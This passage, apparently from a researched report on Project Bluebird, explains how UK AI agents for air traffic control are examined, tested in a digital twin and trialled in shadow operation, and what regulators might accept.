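| No learning in service | Fixed rules, and a learned aircraft model that engineers can freeze | Easy to meet | Easy to meet |
| Declared operating conditions | Fixed lanes, crews that comply, and no severe weather | Mostly met on paper | Partly met |
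| Proof of safe performance | A few simple scenarios, with no published rates | Not met | Not met |
| Instructions that suit voice control | Standard clearances, but no count of them | Plausible, but untested | Met only for the simpler task |
| Explanations for controllers | A simple display of the agent's plans | Promising, but untested | Not met |
| Explanations for engineers and investigators | A record that leads from each conflict to the clearance | Largely met, except for the learned aircraft model | Partly met |
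| Safe response to failure | The 15-minute test and the fallback | Designed, but not demonstrated | Not met |
| Effective human oversight | A controller can review each clearance | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |
| The controller makes the decision | Depends on how the provider uses the agent | Met if it only advises | Met if it only advises |

Mallard's advantage is clearest when an authority wants to understand a decision. It is weakest when the authority wants performance figures, because Mallard has no published failure rate, whereas the learned Bluebird agent has one, although it is high.

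The two approaches also use computing power at different times. A learned agent needs long training but then responds almost instantly. Mallard needs no training of its own but has to search while aircraft are moving. This lets it simulate the traffic actually in the sector, including combinations nobody anticipated, whereas a learned agent can only apply what it learned from its training traffic.

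Mallard's mistakes are easier to correct than a neural network's. If controllers dislike how Mallard handles overtaking, an engineer can reorder one list, whereas retraining a neural network could alter its behaviour everywhere. But even a small change to the list can lead the search to a different plan for a whole sector, so the developer would still have to repeat the tests.

Mallard's rules also prevent it from inventing a manoeuvre, so its solutions can be only as good as the controllers' methods in its library. Kent and colleagues hope to extend the library by showing controllers the agent's solutions and asking what they would have done instead. A learned agent might discover a better method, but it might also find one that no controller would recognise or accept.

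Dense traffic is difficult for Mallard because the agent repairs conflicts two aircraft at a time. Four aircraft converging on the same point form six pairs, and five form ten. One repair can separate several pairs, but a limit of three repairs may still be too low. Kent and colleagues accept that Mallard may be unable to handle tight groups of aircraft.

The dependence on lanes is a more serious limit in Europe. Airlines can now plan their own paths through much of the upper airspace (free route airspace), where Mallard's spacing sum does not apply. Mallard's designers would also hand control back to people or other tools when storms force aircraft off their routes. Controllers would then face the "left-over" problem that IFATCA describes, which readable rules do not solve. A provider would have to give controllers enough practice without the agent and reduce traffic before a storm arrives.

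Developers could also combine the two approaches. A learned model could predict which strategy Mallard should try first, based on which ones had worked in similar traffic. The search would then reach a good plan sooner. A bad prediction would mostly waste computing time, because every plan would still have to pass the simulation. The simulator's accuracy would matter as much as before.

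## How can an agent be tested before live use?

An agent can take the examination that trainee controllers take, handle large amounts of simulated traffic, and then work on live data without its instructions being sent to pilots. Project Bluebird, the British research programme behind Agent Mallard, has given the trainee examination to two agents, and neither passed. It has built a digital twin for the simulated traffic tests. It planned the live-data trial for 2026, but there appears to be no published result.

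### One project, several agents

NATS and UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, pay for Project Bluebird. More than 40 specialists from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*.

NATS presents the agents as possible advisers to controllers. The Turing Institute told Aerospace America that the researchers want to see how far they can get with an agent that controls traffic by itself, and will then turn to more realistic uses. Marc Thomas of NATS said the ambitious goal is also useful because regulators may never write rules on advanced automation if nobody pushes for them.

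Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents, which range from written rules to neural networks trained by trial and error. The project needed one test for all of them. Carvell and colleagues discuss human-in-the-loop testing, in which people judge the software as it runs. They argue that researchers have usually simplified air traffic control to suit their technology, so good results reveal little about the real job. They therefore took their test from the profession.

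### Machine Basic Training

New trainees at NATS's college spend five months on a course called Area Basic. They study subjects such as law and weather, and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in Medway, a fictional sector. Someone plays the pilots over a simulated radio. Trainees who pass still need more advanced training before they can control real aircraft.

Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course with controllers and instructors, and call the result Machine Basic Training. Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their designers like, but the examination exercises stay hidden. Machine Basic Training covers four of the six competencies on which the college grades trainees.

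| Competency | What a trainee has to show | Machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay apart, and would do so without further instructions | Included |
| Controlling | Turns, climbs and descents achieve the sector's goals | Included |
| Planning | Plans allow for traffic that has yet to arrive | Included |
| Coordination | Flights leave the sector as agreed with its neighbours | Partly included; the agreements are fixed |
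| Communication | Correct radio phrases and good use of the frequency | Left out, apart from timely handovers |
| Human factors | Resilience after mistakes and attitude to training | Left out |

The machine version of the examination assesses 39 of the 64 detailed criteria fully and 3 partly, and leaves out the other 22. Agents do not have to check pilots' readbacks or agree with the next sector how to resolve a conflict. They can also transmit several instructions at once, which is impossible on a real frequency. The examination is therefore lenient about heavy radio use, a serious weakness of the learned Bluebird agent that gave two aircraft an instruction every 22 seconds.

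An agent controls traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, the agent must be rated satisfactory in every competency. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error seldom fails an agent, but a pattern of errors may.

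### How Hawk and Falcon performed

Two agents have taken the examination: the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon. Both took it in January 2025, and a revised version of Hawk took it again in August.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
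| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its designers made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Its routes were efficient, but less like the orderly methods the college teaches. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. The designers then changed Hawk's rules so that it spotted conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every flight reached its exit level.

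Both agents failed on safety, although neither let aircraft come too close. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation. For Hawk, the assessor noted six such failures and one unsafe clearance, after which Hawk assigned headings retrospectively. By the college's standard, a clearance is unsafe if it works only because the wind and the pilot behave as expected.

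Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a pass after the second round. This description is generous, because the only competency Hawk lacks is the most important one.

In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, says the agent whose planning horizon the researchers had shortened failed because it lacked processing power. He considers its design sound. He may be right for an agent that searches or optimises, and running faster code would test his explanation. But a lack of processing power does not explain Hawk's results, which improved when the designers changed its logic.

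The grades seem reasonably reliable. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently mark each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by trainees. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Instructors were as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees. Their agreement was far better than chance, but they still differed often enough to need an assessor above them.

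A larger weakness is that three runs provide only 90 minutes of evidence. An agent that lost separation twice an hour on average would still have a 5% chance of finishing them without a loss. Counting failures to ensure separation helps a great deal, because they are much more common than losses and reveal a bad method before it causes a loss.

### Does an examination for people suit a machine?

Examiners can judge a trainee on 90 minutes of evidence because they already know a lot about people. They can presume that a trainee who separates crossing traffic well will also doubt a label that shows an airliner at twice its normal speed, understand why a crew reporting smoke wants to land, and ask for help when confused. The examination doesn't test these other abilities, so an agent could pass it without having them.

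In January, for example, Hawk did not try to turn a descending aircraft in a circle to give it time to descend when it was going to miss its exit level. The assessor expected a trainee to think of that.

In a more dangerous case, an agent that has passed every exercise might, once in service, clear a flight to climb above crossing traffic, and the aircraft stops 2,000 feet short because of a pressurisation fault. A controller who had never seen this would notice that the climb had ended and realise that the crew were busy. An agent programmed or trained on the assumption that aircraft reach their cleared level might keep predicting a climb and repeat an instruction that the crew cannot follow.

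An undetected weakness in an agent can also affect more sectors than one in a controller, who works one position at a time. A provider might run copies of the agent in every sector, and all of them would have the same weakness.

Hawk's designers used the assessor's detailed comments to improve it. If the August resit used the same exercises as the January examination, part of the improvement may apply only to those exercises. Trainees can face any of 12 versions of the examination, as Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) note in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. Each new version of an agent should be tested on exercises that have not influenced its design.

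Carvell and colleagues do not claim that passing would make an agent ready for service. They chose the course because it is simpler than real operations but keeps the core of the task. They want to add probabilistic aircraft behaviour, airport departures and flights outside controlled airspace, and they see a machine equivalent of the human-factors competency as a critical part of future work. They think any assessment must include expert judgement because simple numerical scores miss much of what makes control good or bad.

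Their best answer to unfamiliar cases is the safety competency. An agent that always ensures separation does not need to foresee why a pilot responds late or the wind changes. In the pressurisation example, such an agent would have kept the climbing flight below the crossing traffic until the two had passed each other. Always ensuring separation protects against many surprises, but not against false data or a crew that has to leave its cleared level in an emergency.

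### Tests that would fill the gap

Human trainees do not go straight from this examination to live traffic either. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reports that full training takes three years. An agent also needs later stages of testing, which should directly check what examiners take for granted in people.

| Ability presumed in a person | Possible test for an agent |
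|---|---|
| Notices that information is wrong | Give it a false altitude or late radar data |
| Notices that a crew has misunderstood | Make simulated pilots follow the wrong instruction |
| Copes with an event nobody practised | Stage emergencies that its designers have not seen |
| Asks for help in time | Increase the traffic until it can no longer cope |
| Applies its skills elsewhere | Use sectors and seasons kept out of its development |

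BluebirdDT's simulated pilots can already misinterpret clearances, but researchers still have to set up events such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand. They also use large language models to write traffic scenarios from a text request. Keane and colleagues report that, with automatic feedback on its errors, GPT-5 produced the requested numbers of aircraft, routes and interactions in every benchmark. This makes it easy to produce varied scenarios, although someone still has to think of requesting the dangerous combinations.

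Simulation can also supply much more evidence than an examination. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one computer could simulate 1,200 hours of traffic a day if the agent kept up. After 300,000 hours without a loss of separation, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such losses was below 1 in 100,000 hours. Simulating those hours would take 250 days on one computer or 10 days on 25. But the claim would apply to real aircraft only if the twin were accurate enough.

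### How researchers check the twin

BluebirdDT, a digital twin, draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Users choose one or more sectors to simulate, and the twin replays the real traffic around those sectors. When a flight enters a simulated sector, the agent takes control of it and the twin starts calculating how the aircraft moves.

Keane and colleagues set out how to justify trust in this system with an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports narrower claims, which together support a main claim. Their main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. Eleven narrower claims, in four groups, support it.

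| Part of the twin | Claims | Standard of comparison | An error it should reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 1–2 | The real world | A record shows "descend now" for a flight told to descend when ready |
| Virtual airspace | 3–5 | The input data | A speed limit of "220 knots or more" becomes exactly 220 |
| Trajectory predictor | 6–8 | Replayed flights | Simulated aircraft descend too fast |
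| Work with agents | 9–11 | Controllers' performance and judgement | An instruction arrives too late to be useful |

Each group depends on the one before it. Even a perfect predictor would give wrong results if the records contained the wrong clearance. The case also requires developers to write down their assumptions, so that a regulator can dispute them.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin has met this standard. Their case sets out the evidence they need and provides some of it.

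Pepper and colleagues compared the digital twin's predictions with a week of real flights from July 2019. The most useful results are for descending Boeing 737-800s, because the 737-800 is the most common type in this airspace and descent is its hardest phase of flight to predict. The twin's average error was 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 23 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for the conventional BADA model.

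That is a clear improvement, but the remaining error is large. The test was also easier because the test week fell in the same summer as the predictor's training data, which covered July to September 2019. The test therefore provides no evidence about winter winds or more recent traffic.

A twin used to test an agent also has to reproduce the spread of real behaviour, including unusually slow descents. Keane and colleagues compared how long simulated and real 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent. Making the two distributions match would require shifting the times by 32 seconds on average, during which an aircraft at 400 knots covers about 3.5 NM. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for this measure, because a suitable threshold depends on the aircraft type and the amount of data.

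For the examination, the twin imitates the college's simulator instead of real aircraft. Carvell and colleagues replayed trainees' instructions through the twin and found average errors of at most 0.26 NM horizontally and 37 feet vertically. Depending on the exercise, 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 NM and 500 feet of their original paths. The researchers checked the rest by hand to make sure no conflict had appeared or vanished.

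This shows that agents face almost the same examination as trainees, but not that the simulated aircraft fly like real ones. The tolerance would also be far too loose for a safety test, because position errors of 2.5 NM for each of two aircraft could add up to the whole 5 NM separation minimum.

### From a safe simulation to a real loss of separation

Suppose flight F is at flight level 360 and has to descend through the level of flight G, which is crossing at level 330. In 2 minutes and 15 seconds, they will be less than 5 NM apart. By then F has to be at least 1,000 feet below G, at level 320 or lower. The agent clears F to descend to level 300.

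| | In the twin | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| F's rate of descent | 2,000 feet per minute | 1,434 feet per minute |
| Height lost in 2 minutes 15 seconds | 4,500 feet | About 3,230 feet |
| F's distance below G | 1,500 feet | About 230 feet |
| Result | Safe | Loss of separation |

The two rates differ by 566 feet per minute, the twin's average error for this type. An error of only about 220 feet per minute would have been enough. Momentary errors partly cancel out over two minutes, so the example does not show how often this would happen. But an agent could repeat the manoeuvre thousands of times in the twin with a perfect record.

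A controller trained to ensure separation would stop F at level 340 until G had passed. F would then stay 1,000 feet above G whether it descended quickly or slowly. A developer can therefore make the agent less dependent on the twin by having the agent rely on assigned levels wherever possible, and on predicted rates only where the margin is wide.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent receives the same information as the controllers on duty, at the same time, but nobody uses its output. Bluebird plans to send flight data one way, out of the control centre at Swanwick. The agent would instruct digital copies of the aircraft in the twin, and researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'.

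The team began with recorded traffic. In an early trial, an agent controlled flights between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results promising but gave Aerospace America no figures. Controllers' comments exposed mistakes in the digital twin, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

A shadow trial is a good way to test the twin and the agent on live data without any risk to aircraft. Live data can be late, incomplete or wrong, whereas historical data have usually been cleaned. Keane and colleagues want the twin to warn when data become too old or when traffic falls outside the conditions it was built for, and they plan to check the live stream against the archive afterwards. The agent has to receive the traffic picture and reply within about six seconds, before the next radar update.

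It is less useful for showing whether the agent's decisions would have worked. Suppose the agent turns a flight by 10 degrees and the real controller does not. At 450 knots, the digital aircraft is about 13 NM from the real one after ten minutes. From the turn onwards, the agent is controlling a simulation that only started from live traffic, and the twin's errors matter as much as before.

Researchers could instead return every aircraft to its real position every few minutes and compare the agent's next clearance with the controller's. This keeps the traffic real but never shows how the agent's full plan would have turned out. Disagreement also doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, since two good controllers may resolve the same conflict differently. Instructors would have to judge a sample of the disagreements, preferably without knowing which solution was the agent's.

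Evidence also accumulates slowly. A six-month trial in one sector, running 16 hours a day, would provide about 2,900 hours. Even with no losses of separation, it could only support a claim of less than one loss per 970 hours or so. Because nobody acts on the agent's advice, the trial cannot show whether controllers would catch its mistakes.

### The latest trials

By January 2026, Bluebird had access to live operational data, but Keane and colleagues wrote that the twin's ability to use them was still in development. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) reported two national awards for the project but did not mention a shadow trial. The project was due to end this year.

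In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on the digital twin to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). The Project Bluebird team has also released an open-source version of the twin and set up a public competition to build agents for it, as described in *BluebirdATC*. Outside developers can now test agents in the same environment, which should make results easier to compare.

Another British trial, Operation Blue Skies, will affect real flights over the North Atlantic. It uses AI to predict where small changes of altitude would prevent contrails that warm the climate. According to Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), crews will receive the changes through normal air traffic control channels this winter and next. The trial will cost £5 million over 30 months (University of Cambridge, *Operation Blue Skies takes off*, 2026). The AI does not keep aircraft apart,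 so the trial will provide no evidence that an agent can do so.

In the EU, there appears to be no published examination or live shadow trial of a comparable agent. Carvell and colleagues consider EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions. It uses hand-written methods instead of recent AI and was not in operation when they wrote.

### What regulators would accept

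No regulator appears to have said how much an examination pass or a successful shadow trial would count towards approving an agent for live use. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certifies the Area Basic course as training for people, and its approval does not cover software. Pepper and colleagues found no detailed published standards for using either digital twins or machine learning in ATM.

The form of the evidence would at least be familiar to the authority, which already recommends assurance cases for safety-critical systems. Keane and colleagues linked many of their claims to EASA's Issue 02, but left out its sections on safety, security and explainability because their case covers only the twin's accuracy and realism. A provider would have to add those sections before asking to use an agent in live operations.

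EASA's draft Issue 03 treats shadow operations as a source of evidence that a system improves safety. Regulators would therefore probably accept a good shadow trial as support for claims about live data, monitoring and performance in ordinary traffic, but not as proof that an agent can issue clearances alone. The next reasonable step would be a trial in light traffic in which a controller approves every clearance and speaks to the pilots.

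A regulator would also have to decide whether to assess the agent and the twin separately. Keane and colleagues assume the two can be separated for testing, but acknowledge that they might behave unexpectedly together in live use. They hope to let the twin adjust its predictions using live radar data, but note that current certification processes do not allow this kind of learning in service. To get approval, the provider would probably have to freeze both and repeat the relevant tests whenever it changed either one.
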